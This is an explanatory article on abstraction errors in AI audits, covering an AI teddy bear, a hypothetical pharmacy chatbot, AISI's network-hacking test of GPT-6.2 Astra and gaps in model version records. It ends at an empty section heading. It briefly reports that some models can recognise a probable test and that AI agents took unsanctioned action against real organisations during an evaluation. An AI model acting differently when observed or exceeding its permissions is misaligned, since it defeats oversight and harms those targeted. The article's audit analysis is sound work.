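# Abstraction errors in AI audits: when the system tested is not the system in use

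## What an AI audit is and what an abstraction error is

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system or the company behind it. A qualified party conducts it to assure others that a claim is true or that the system meets a standard. Auditors can rarely examine everything their conclusion covers. They test one version of a model, through one interface, with one set of prompts, and then report on something larger. An abstraction error is a wrong conclusion reached by treating the tested part or stand-in as enough to judge the whole.

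When OpenAI prepared its model GPT-4o for deployment, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, probed it for disallowed content such as illegal erotica, violence and self-harm (OpenAI, *GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). A year later, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) described Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear that ran GPT-4o by default and told testers where to find knives, pills and matches in a house. Even if OpenAI's testing was entirely sound, a parent could have learned very little about the bear from it.

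When asked where to find knives, the bear named a kitchen drawer or a knife block on the countertop and advised asking an adult for help. Nobody would object to that answer from a chatbot on a cook's phone, and a tester looking for violent content would have had no reason to record it. It is a problem in a toy because a child is likely to be asking. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues, of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, that it permits no users under 13 on its models, and pointed them to policies that require companies building on those models to keep minors safe. It then suspended the toymaker, FoloToy, for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). So OpenAI did not itself make an abstraction error here, but a buyer who assumed the bear was fine because experts had tested GPT-4o would have made one.

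### Audit, evaluation, verification

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. In that paper, verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a company used a stated amount of computing power in training. Evaluation means measuring or characterising the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. OpenAI's work with outside testers was an evaluation, while checking that it involved more than 100 people would be verification. An audit can include both, but it has to be systematic, and others have to be able to rely on the result. The "frontier" audits proposed in the paper also require an independent third party with deep access to non-public information.

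*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, uses a broader definition. It counts any independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations as an audit, as long as the purpose is accountability. An outsider with no contract or inside access can conduct one, and PIRG's toy test seems to qualify. The disagreement matters little for abstraction errors, because both kinds of auditor examine one thing and draw conclusions about another.

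### Model, system, setting, company

Neither definition settles what the thing under audit is, and reports often run four different objects together.

The model is only the weights, the numbers that training produces. The system is the model plus everything else that shapes its behaviour in use: standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools, memory, the routing of requests among several models, and the interface. GPT-4o is a model, and Kumma is a system whose owner could change its model through a web page. When testers switched Kumma to a model from another developer, Mistral, and asked how to light a match, it gave a four-step demonstration that ended with blowing the match out like a birthday candle. They could not have predicted that answer by testing GPT-4o.

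What a toymaker builds around the model probably matters as much. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, refused most of the questions about dangerous objects. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but Murray and colleagues could not establish which model the rocket used, so the comparison is loose. It still fits a general point about testing models in isolation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that developers embed models in pipelines of data collection, infrastructure and downstream decisions, so a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) gives only a limited view of how the whole system will behave.

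A system also has a setting of use, which includes the people involved, the task and how much those people let the system decide. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, treats readiness for deployment as specific to one configuration and one scope of delegation. An employer might let the model assess qualifications but set selection rules and approve exceptions elsewhere in the workflow. Evidence that the model assesses qualifications well would not justify letting it set the rules or approve exceptions.

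The company also has other models and systems, computing hardware, and people who decide what to release and when. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026 and found that it now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, while toys from two other companies gave sexually explicit answers. The retest is good evidence about Kumma, but much weaker evidence about FoloToy's other AI toys or how the company decides that a toy is ready to sell.

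### The error and why to expect it

Brundage and colleagues define an abstraction error as reaching the wrong conclusion by treating "a partial or simplified unit of analysis" as sufficient for judging the risk of a whole system and organisation. They argue that an audit can be right about the artifact or process it examined and still be "wrong in the way that matters" about the company's overall risk. An accurate favourable finding becomes misleading when someone takes it as representative.

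Since the error lies in the inference, people other than the auditor can make it. A regulator or customer can read a carefully limited report as saying that the system has no problems. Financial auditors call a similar problem the "expectations gap", the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor set out to do. Using a stand-in is not in itself an error. Birhane and colleagues accept the practice where auditors cannot reach the real product, and they cite a study of bias in an open-source image generator that found problems researchers later discovered in similar commercial products. Every test leaves something out, so what matters is whether the omission would have changed the conclusion.

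Brundage and colleagues give three reasons to expect abstraction errors at the companies with the most capable models. First, risk there arises from interactions among internal processes, AI systems and the rest of the company's technology, so an inspection of any single piece can miss it. Second, many of the relevant systems and decisions are private and change quickly, so an auditor may not know what is missing or may be describing an outdated arrangement. Third, auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, examine what is easiest to inspect instead of what carries the most risk. For example, an auditor can probe a public chatbot with an ordinary account but needs the company to grant access to an internal tool with wider permissions.

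They describe at least four patterns:

- Portfolio blindness, where the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.
- Configuration drift, where the instructions, filters, tools or routing around a model differ from the set-up the auditor tested, even if the model is the same.
- Safe components in an unsafe assembly, where parts that pass on their own enable harm once someone combines them.
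- Boundary mismatch in security, where a company guards its public interface well and leaves its model weights or training infrastructure exposed.

The mistake can also lead an auditor to overstate the danger. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls, but an auditor who looked only at the model would not take those controls into account.

Brundage and colleagues say that these are not rare edge cases, and they conclude that the company is the best level at which to form a confident judgement. Their reasons are persuasive, but they are based on how AI companies work rather than on a count of misleading audits, so how often each pattern actually deceives anyone is still an empirical question. Their proposal also covers only companies that develop frontier models. For companies that only build products on those models, they recommend further assessment of each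 deployment. FoloToy seems to fall in the second group, so a very thorough audit of OpenAI could miss the bear unless the auditor looked at how OpenAI polices the developers who use its models.

### The five traps of 2019

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) had already used the phrase "abstraction error" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, about research on making machine learning fair. Computer science students learn early to describe a system as a black box, by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Researchers had applied this habit to fairness and looked for it in the technical tool alone. Selbst and colleagues objected that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that the tool is only one part of those systems. They argued that calling the tool fair by itself is a category error, or in their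 words an abstraction error, and described five traps that follow from it.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" defines the framing trap as a failure to model the entire system over which fairness is supposed to hold. Its example is a score that predicts how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The vendor may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But the guarantee covers only the score, and a judge decides whom to detain. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If the judge follows every recommendation in one group and overrides half the detentions in the other, the court will detain 30 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 15 in the second, even though the tool met the vendor's guarantee.

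People fall into the portability trap when they move a tool from one social context to another, for example from predicting loan default to predicting reoffending. Even two court districts may differ enough in their concerns about fairness for the transfer to fail.

The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a concept like fairness. Part of that meaning is procedural. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Part of the meaning is also open to dispute. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, had unequal error rates across racial groups. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that the tool was fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Vadlamani and colleagues show that an auditing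 tool can validate both claims, since each side specified fairness differently. Which specification a court should use cannot be settled by calculation.

The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion, and their habits may change as they get used to the scores. A score for dangerousness may also shift sentencing towards locking people up to prevent crime, and away from other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation, that are not scored.

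The solutionism trap, finally, is the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. Murray and colleagues raise a similar concern about toys when they ask whether anyone should be so eager to make AI companions for children, a question that a better filter on the bear's vocabulary would not address.

Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, such as an institution or a possible human decision. They do not want anyone to model the whole of society, because that would lose the benefits of abstraction. They also want evaluators to recognise which parts are inside the boundary, so that others can tell what a guarantee of fairness covers.

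The 2026 usage also puts the company inside the boundary. In the bail example, the missing pieces are the judge and the court. For Brundage and colleagues, they include unreleased models, internal tools, data centres and the staff who sign off a launch. An auditor could account for every person in the courtroom and never learn that the vendor had left its model weights on a badly protected server. But the newer usage is not wider in every respect. Brundage and colleagues leave what they call structural risks outside their design focus, including the slow loss of skills as people hand analytical work to AI. These risks look much like the ripple effects described in 2019, so an audit of the company could miss problems that a study of the social setting would find.

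### Validity, mistakes and fraud

Two terms from measurement theory help to locate where an inference fails. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. A mathematics exam written in difficult English partly measures reading, so a pupil who is new to the language may fail it despite being good at arithmetic. Context validity is how well a result from one setting holds in the setting of use. Passing a driving test on dry suburban roads shows little about how a learner would drive on a motorway in snow. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to safeguard both properties, and they call context validity "ecological validity".

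Construct validity and context validity can fail independently. An audit that counts how often a model refuses to write erotica, and reports the count as a measure of child safety, has a construct validity problem, because much that is unsuitable for a four-year-old is neither erotic nor forbidden. If an audit measures the right thing but only in short exchanges, it has a context validity problem when children talk to the toy all afternoon. In 2025, all three toys that Murray and colleagues could fully test tended to dodge mature topics early in a conversation. Daily Voice reported that, a year later, the safety filters of the two worst toys became less reliable as conversations went on.

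An abstraction error can occur even when the test itself was run perfectly, unlike a mistake inside the test, such as a scoring script that counts refusals as harmful answers. Carefully repeating the test will expose the faulty script but not an abstraction error, because the repeat gives the same correct result and people draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

Fraud is different again, because someone intends the false impression. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's "dieselgate", in which the carmaker sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution during it. The result resembles an abstraction error, since the car behaved differently on the test stand than on the road, and a regulator who saw only the test figures could not have told deceit from an honest mismatch. If the company is honest, an auditor can often find the gap by asking what differs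 between the test and normal use, but catching a dishonest company takes evidence that does not depend on its word. Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud. Brundage and colleagues do the same, noting that audits at the lower levels of their assurance scale may catch unintentional misstatements but are less likely to detect deliberate deception.

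## How a test result becomes a claim about a deployed system

An abstraction error lies in the inference from test to conclusion, so an auditor can look for one by writing out that inference. For example, a pharmacy might have a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. An auditor sends it 3,000 questions about doses, and none of the answers recommends a dangerous amount. The pharmacy then wants to tell customers that they can safely ask the chatbot about doses.

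Getting from the auditor's result to the pharmacy's claim takes four steps, and the 3,000 answers alone do not justify any of them. Each step depends on linking assumptions, which are statements that must be true for a result on the tested object (what the auditor examined) to hold for the target system (what the conclusion is about).

### From a score to a risk

The score describes 3,000 particular answers. To support a claim about this configuration, such as "set up this way, the chatbot rarely recommends a dangerous dose", the auditor needs enough questions to rule out luck and a measure that detects dangerous recommendations. A scoring script that flags only numbers above the maximum daily dose would miss an answer like "have a couple more if it still hurts".

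Next, the auditor extends the claim to the served system, the one customers use. This assumes that the model version and configuration are the same as in the test and that nothing relevant has changed since. But the auditor may have sent the questions through the API, the interface that software uses to reach a model, while customers use an app that adds a search tool and its own instructions. Or the two systems may have matched on the day of the test, and the pharmacy may have switched to a different model a month later.

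The auditor also needs representative inputs to say how the served system behaves with real users. A pharmacist writing test questions will tend to name the drug, the dose and the patient's age, but a customer may write "can i take 2 more" four messages after mentioning kidney trouble. The auditor must assume, too, that the chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is not guaranteed, because some models can recognise a probable test.

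The risk from a chatbot that answers dosing questions depends on more than its failure rate with real users, even if that rate is correct. It also depends on how many people ask, whether they act on the answer, how badly a wrong dose would hurt them, and whether a pharmacist sees the conversation first. Two shops could run the same chatbot with the same failure rate and have very different risks if one sells vitamins and the other dispenses opioids.

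One false assumption can invalidate the conclusion, even if the others hold. If an auditor were 90% sure of each of the six assumptions (right measure, same version, same configuration, no change since the test, representative inputs, and same behaviour when unobserved) and they were independent, the probability that all six held would be only 53%. In practice they are probably correlated, since a company that tracks its versions is likely to track its configurations too, and some violations would not affect the conclusion. The figure only illustrates why an auditor should not treat several fairly safe assumptions as one safe assumption.

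Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption carries the burden of proof. They apply this to claims about a system's behaviour, but it extends naturally to who must show that the linking assumptions hold. If a regulator presumes that the served chatbot matches the tested one, a critic with no inside access has to prove otherwise. If the regulator presumes nothing, the pharmacy, which has the evidence, has to produce it.

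Cen and Alur also argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning that they can send queries of their choice and see the responses without seeing the system's internals. One of their reasons is that such evidence can be definitively attributed to the AI system. This holds only for the system that answered, so an auditor who queried the API still needs a reason to think that the app behaves the same way. Another reason is that a black-box audit needs no updating when the developer changes how it trains the model, because the method doesn't depend on the model's internals. The auditor can reuse the 3,000 questions on the new model, but the old score does not apply to it.

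Outsiders usually cannot easily check whether a test result applies to the deployed system. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether its conclusions generalise. Their scale of assurance partly reflects this problem, since auditors at the higher levels assume less and rely less on what the company tells them.

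### Several configurations under one name

The pharmacy's chatbot has one name, but the company may be running more than one configuration behind it. In that case the failure rate that matters to customers as a group is a weighted average:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of traffic × failure rate of that configuration)

The sum runs over every configuration in service, and the shares add up to 100%.

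The auditor found 0 failures in 3,000 prompts and can therefore report with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. If each answer had a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of 3,000 safe answers in a row would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of clean prompts gives approximately the same limit. The calculation is valid only if the prompts can be treated as a random sample of the questions the claim covers.

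Now suppose that the auditor worked in the mornings, and that in the evening rush the pharmacy switches to a cheaper variant. The variant handles 20% of all traffic and gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time. The served failure rate can then be as high as:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.08% + 0.40% = 0.48%

The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.48%, nearly five times the auditor's figure of 0.1%. If customers asked a million questions a day, up to 4,800 answers would be dangerous instead of up to 1,000, and 4,000 of them would come from a variant the auditor did not test. The risk is also higher than average for some customers, since someone who writes only in the evening faces a 2% failure rate.

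We know the 2% only because the example stipulates it. If the auditor knew that the variant existed but not how often it failed, the only safe bound would assume that it always fails, giving 0.08% + 20%, or about 20%. Nobody expects a pharmacy to deploy a chatbot that is always wrong, but that expectation comes from general knowledge, not from the audit. Assuming that the variant fails no more often than the tested configuration lowers the bound from about 20% to 0.1%, a factor of 200, without any further testing.

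Running more prompts reduces uncertainty about the configuration tested, but it doesn't correct for testing the wrong one. If the auditor ran ten times as many prompts and got 30,000 clean answers, the bound for the tested configuration would fall to about 0.01%, but the served rate could still reach 0.008% + 0.40%, or about 0.41%. Even with an infinite number of morning prompts, the served rate could still be 0.40%.

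Testing the right system is far more informative, even with a small sample. Sending 150 prompts to the evening variant would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. The auditor could also have sent the original 3,000 prompts through the live app at the hours when customers use it. About 600 would have reached the variant, and about 12 of those would probably have produced dangerous answers, even if the auditor didn't know there were two configurations. An auditor with access to both configurations can also run the same small sample on each and use the results to correct the original estimate.

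### Which differences matter

An auditor can always find another difference between the test and normal use, but most of these differences are irrelevant. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data, have developed a theory for identifying the ones that matter. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) calls the problem transportability and asks when researchers may apply a causal effect measured by experiment in one population to another population that they can only observe.

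They complain that most earlier writing on the subject lists "threats", explanations of what might go wrong, and rarely states "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which the transfer would be justified. They say researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism of it. The usual limitations paragraph in a test report has the same weakness, since a warning that results may not generalise gives the reader no way to work out whether they do.

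In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, the researchers can take the effects from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks New York, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment instead of letting people choose it. Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. It would then help 20% of people in a city split evenly between the two groups, and 24% in a city where 70% are older. This is the traffic formula with age groups in place of configurations. The pharmacy's auditor was in a worse position than the Los Angeles researchers, comparable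 to running their trial without any older people.

In a similar example, the researchers have recorded language skill instead of age, and skill differs between the cities. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier in life, the Los Angeles result transfers without adjustment, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If skill differs because New Yorkers are older, the researchers have to adjust. The data on skill, treatment and outcome look alike in both cases, so the researchers need to know why skill differs to tell which case applies. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one.

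The hour of the day can also be a proxy in the pharmacy example. The auditor wrote in the mornings, but many customers write in the evenings. The hour has no effect on the model's weights, so the auditor can ignore it if the pharmacy runs one configuration all day. But if the pharmacy routes its evening traffic to a different configuration, the hour is a proxy for the configuration, just as language skill was a proxy for age. Comparing timestamps would show the difference in hours but not whether it matters. To find out, the auditor would have to ask how the routing works or test in the evening.

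Another complication arises when the treatment changes the variable that researchers want to use as a weight, such as a blood marker through which a drug affects a disease. The weights must then reflect the marker levels people have when they take the drug, not the levels in the general population. The same problem occurs in chatbot conversations, where a vague first answer leads to a different second question than a clear one would. An auditor who replays a fixed list of questions, or even real questions that customers asked an older model, may therefore be using the wrong mix for the system now in service.

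Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram, which shows causes and effects and marks each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both, and a critic can see and dispute that assumption. If every variable is marked, no mechanism is assumed to be the same and no finding transfers. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether "commonalities override differences".

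Whether a difference between the tested system and the deployed one matters depends on the claim. Suppose the auditor's copy of the chatbot could not look up customers' order histories. This probably matters little if the claim is that the chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose of a common painkiller. But the test could not support a claim that the chatbot never reveals one customer's prescriptions to another, because the tested copy had no prescriptions to reveal.

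Applying the theory requires knowing which mechanisms two settings share, which the theory itself does not supply. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that specifying these shared mechanisms is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram of either setting. AI auditors have one advantage because the company built both configurations and can in principle list what it changed, whereas nobody has a list of the differences between Los Angeles and New York. Predicting what a listed change will do is harder. A new sentence in a chatbot's instructions could alter its answers in ways that no diagram would reveal, so it is often more practical to test again with the sentence in place.

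### Stand-ins that are worse on purpose

A mismatch between the tested system and the deployed one is harmless if it doesn't affect anything the claim depends on. It can even be useful if the tester knows in which direction it biases the result. For example, engineers may load a bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it. If the bridge holds, it will also hold under normal traffic. They learn less if it gives way, because it might still have carried that traffic.

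Safety testers use the same reasoning when they remove a model's safeguards. If the model cannot do something harmful without them, the deployed system, which is the same model with safeguards, should not be able to do it either. The model's failure therefore supports an upper bound on the deployed system's risk, but its success does not establish that the deployed system is dangerous, because the safeguards might have stopped it. When the test conditions make harm harder than it would be in use, a success also applies to the deployed system, but a failure is only weak evidence that the deployed system cannot do the same thing.

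The upper bound depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the tested version differs from the served one only by lacking restraints. If the served product also has extra tools or a newer model, it may be able to do things that the tested version could not. The second is strong elicitation: the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance, with good prompts, suitable tools and plenty of time. Otherwise, a failure may result more from weak testing than from the model's limits.

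The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, to find out what models can do, it tests them under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. This approach has a drawback. The report discloses that during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Cutting off the internet in response would make the test safer but also less pessimistic, so if a model then failed the test, that would be weaker evidence that the risk is low.

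### The December 2026 network test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test that differs from real use in ways that skew its result in different directions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines whether any of three OpenAI models, working alone, could compromise Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately built a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

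Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with the latter's twelfth run ending early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. The five-hour time in the headlines is less representative, since the median successful run took 15.4 hours, as Constantin (2026) reports further down in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

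AISI concluded that its test results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both Astra models. One way a model can qualify for that rating is by being able to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This is a claim about what the model alone can do, so it was right to test a version without safeguards. A hurried reader might also conclude from the same numbers that a member of the public could use the released product to break into a real company. For that second claim, the known differences between the tested system and the released product can be sorted as follows.

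| Difference between the test and real use | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Raises it |
| No security team was watching or responding | Raises it |
| A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended | Raises it |
| The models had no internet access | Probably lowers it |
| The models had limited time and computing budget, and testers tried only some ways of prompting them | Probably lowers it |
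| The network was smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to navigate |
| AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear for ability; OpenAI tightened safeguards at launch |

Nobody knows how large these opposing effects are, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. The best available clue about the safeguards comes from OpenAI, which reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 59%. Multiplying AISI's success rate by the remaining 8.5% would not give a valid figure for the public product, because the percentage applies to OpenAI's own set of requests, and a determined person can rephrase and try again. But the more capable model also has the stronger safeguards, so a ranking by ability with the safeguards off need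 not match a ranking by risk to the public.

The missing security team is a long-standing gap. Earlier in 2026, AISI noted that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated security controls, according to Thesis9, but no people to notice an intrusion and react. So the test cannot show whether a model would avoid detection on a live network, even if another 100 successful runs raised the statistical bound from 78% to about 97%.

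The setup error affects even the claim about ability. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold would begin, so "from start to finish" slightly overstates what they did. The error also made the test more relevant to the question of what a model could do after an intruder has got in.

Thesis9 reports that AISI wants the results read as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the Astra models' abilities in this environment, given the limits on time and prompting. But the results are not a floor for the public product against a guarded network, where safeguards, defenders and the lack of a head start would all make an attack harder.

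GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to compromise the test network, even though the tested version had no safeguards, faced no defenders and was given a head start. If AISI had elicited the model's full ability, these failures would be good evidence that the public version could not compromise a similar network. But AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts, so the test does not set a firm upper limit on what the public version can do.

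The released GPT-6.2 Astra also has more than one version. Thesis9 describes a more permissive one, with fewer refusals of cyber requests, that OpenAI intends for approved security professionals and continues to monitor. The system AISI tested was probably closer to this version than to the public one, and a claim about "GPT-6.2 Astra" in use should specify the version. AISI intends to run its next version of the range both from outside the network and from a position already inside it, which should show how much the accidental head start helped.

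## When the version served is not the version tested

The pharmacy's evening variant was hypothetical, but real providers also run several versions under one model name, usually for ordinary reasons. If an audit report gives only that name, it may be impossible to tell which version the auditor tested.

### One name, many artifacts

A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 on OpenAI's API. An alias is a stable name, such as gpt-5, that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Aliases let developers use newer models without editing their code, but they make audits harder to interpret because the alias in last year's report may now point to a different model.

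The Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept an unusually clear record of the models behind one alias, deepseek-chat. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under that name, from an early V2 model in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. Some changes were large, such as the March 2025 release, which raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 39.6 to 59.4. DeepSeek changed the model on 22 September 2025 and again on 29 September, so an auditor running a two-week test at the end of that month would have combined results from at least two models in one score.

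Public notices tied these updates to named versions and dates, so they were not silent updates, which change a system's behaviour without such notice. Anyone who knew the date of a test could look up which model had answered. DeepSeek discontinued the name in July 2026 but continued the practice. In August it upgraded deepseek-v4-pro without changing the name, though NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page offers the same release under a dated name. In September DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed requests for it to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture, so even a customer who specified a version number could get a different model.

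Providers also compress models in different ways. Quantization rounds a model's weights to less precise numbers, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The rounding can change the model's answers, sometimes noticeably on hard problems.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and serve. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints, or points of access, for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A composite quality score ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100. The six endpoints with 8-bit weights or a "Turbo"-style label scored on average 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test, and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, than the 13 that served the model at higher precision. The paper gives the gap between the best and worst endpoints on AIME as both 9.5 and 12.5 points, so the composite is the safer figure. It also reports that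 quick general-knowledge tests showed no difference where mathematics and coding tests did. An auditor who compared two hosts using only a quick general-knowledge test could therefore wrongly conclude that they were equivalent.

The labels on those six endpoints gave buyers some warning, but some hosts may serve versions at 8-bit precision or lower without explicit disclosure, according to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts can also limit how much text the same model takes in at once. An audit of how a model handles long contracts might then be impossible to repeat at another host.

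Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, documented four more divergences between companies offering nominally the same model:

- Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.
- Together AI states that it serves gpt-oss-120B in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose its precision.
- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.
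- Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026.

Only the Azure case shows a difference in the system itself. Groq may be using the same precision as Together AI, and a retirement date is not evidence of how a model behaves. But the retirements prevent an auditor who works only through the developer's API from testing models that people still use elsewhere.

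### The missing chain of custody

A chain of custody is a checkable record linking the version someone evaluated to the version customers use. Hospitals keep a similar record for blood samples so doctors know whose blood the laboratory tested. Abraham and Bucknall investigated whether AI companies publish enough for an outsider to make that link.

The study scored nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions covered version names, change logs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The study also assessed seven hosts, companies that run models from several developers, on four separate criteria. Six hosts met three of the four, and Fireworks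 AI met two.

The developers' average is hard to interpret because it combines measures as different as days of notice before a model's retirement and whether a change log is machine-readable. The individual answers are more useful to an auditor.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
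| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider link an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

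These companies do a good deal of testing and publish much of it, but the results are hard to match to a model that customers can call. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety document, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots, and the card does not specify which of them produced the scores. A reader might reasonably guess the snapshot dated August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and may well be right, but that guess becomes less useful as OpenAI adds snapshots.

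Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it identifies the final released snapshot as the one it evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall gave only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is cautious when claiming that the model cannot do something, as long as the released snapshot was among those tested. That score would be a poor estimate of how the released model usually behaves.

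The zero for linking a response to an evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. *Silent Updates* defines it as being able to use public information to match an API response to the evaluation of the served snapshot, which Anthropic seems close to meeting. In discussing the result, however, Abraham and Bucknall ask for proof that the served weights, instructions and filters match the evaluated ones, and a version name supplied by the provider cannot prove this. The looser test would probably be enough for an auditor worried about honest mix-ups, but an auditor worried about deception needs that proof.

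Change logs provide little of the missing information. Eight of the nine developers keep one, but the logs mostly cover launches and prices. Only three describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (this is the count in the paper's scoring; its text gives four), and two flag changes relevant to safety.

Outsiders also can't always check whether the two versions match by running their own tests, because six developers' terms of service may prohibit it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking. The other five restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think this may also cover benchmarks. That reading is plausible for a rival company but less so for a university or a regulator, so the count of six may overstate the obstacle.

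The scorecard has other limits. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not rescore the companies independently. The evidence came only from public documents and ordinary API access. Meta's API was open only to some users for part of the study, which may have lowered the company's score. Most importantly, the study found a lack of proof that the evaluated and served versions match, not evidence that they differ. A company could keep perfect internal records, serve exactly what it tested and still score zero on the questions that matter most here.

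*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reached the same result with 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met its full chain-of-custody criterion in public documentation. This agreement makes it more likely that both studies read the documents correctly, but both covered only what companies publish. The workshop paper also reports four small probes of live systems, which found that behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over time. It concludes that outsiders cannot tell what caused the variation without a public link between the served and evaluated versions.

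### Cases where the versions did differ

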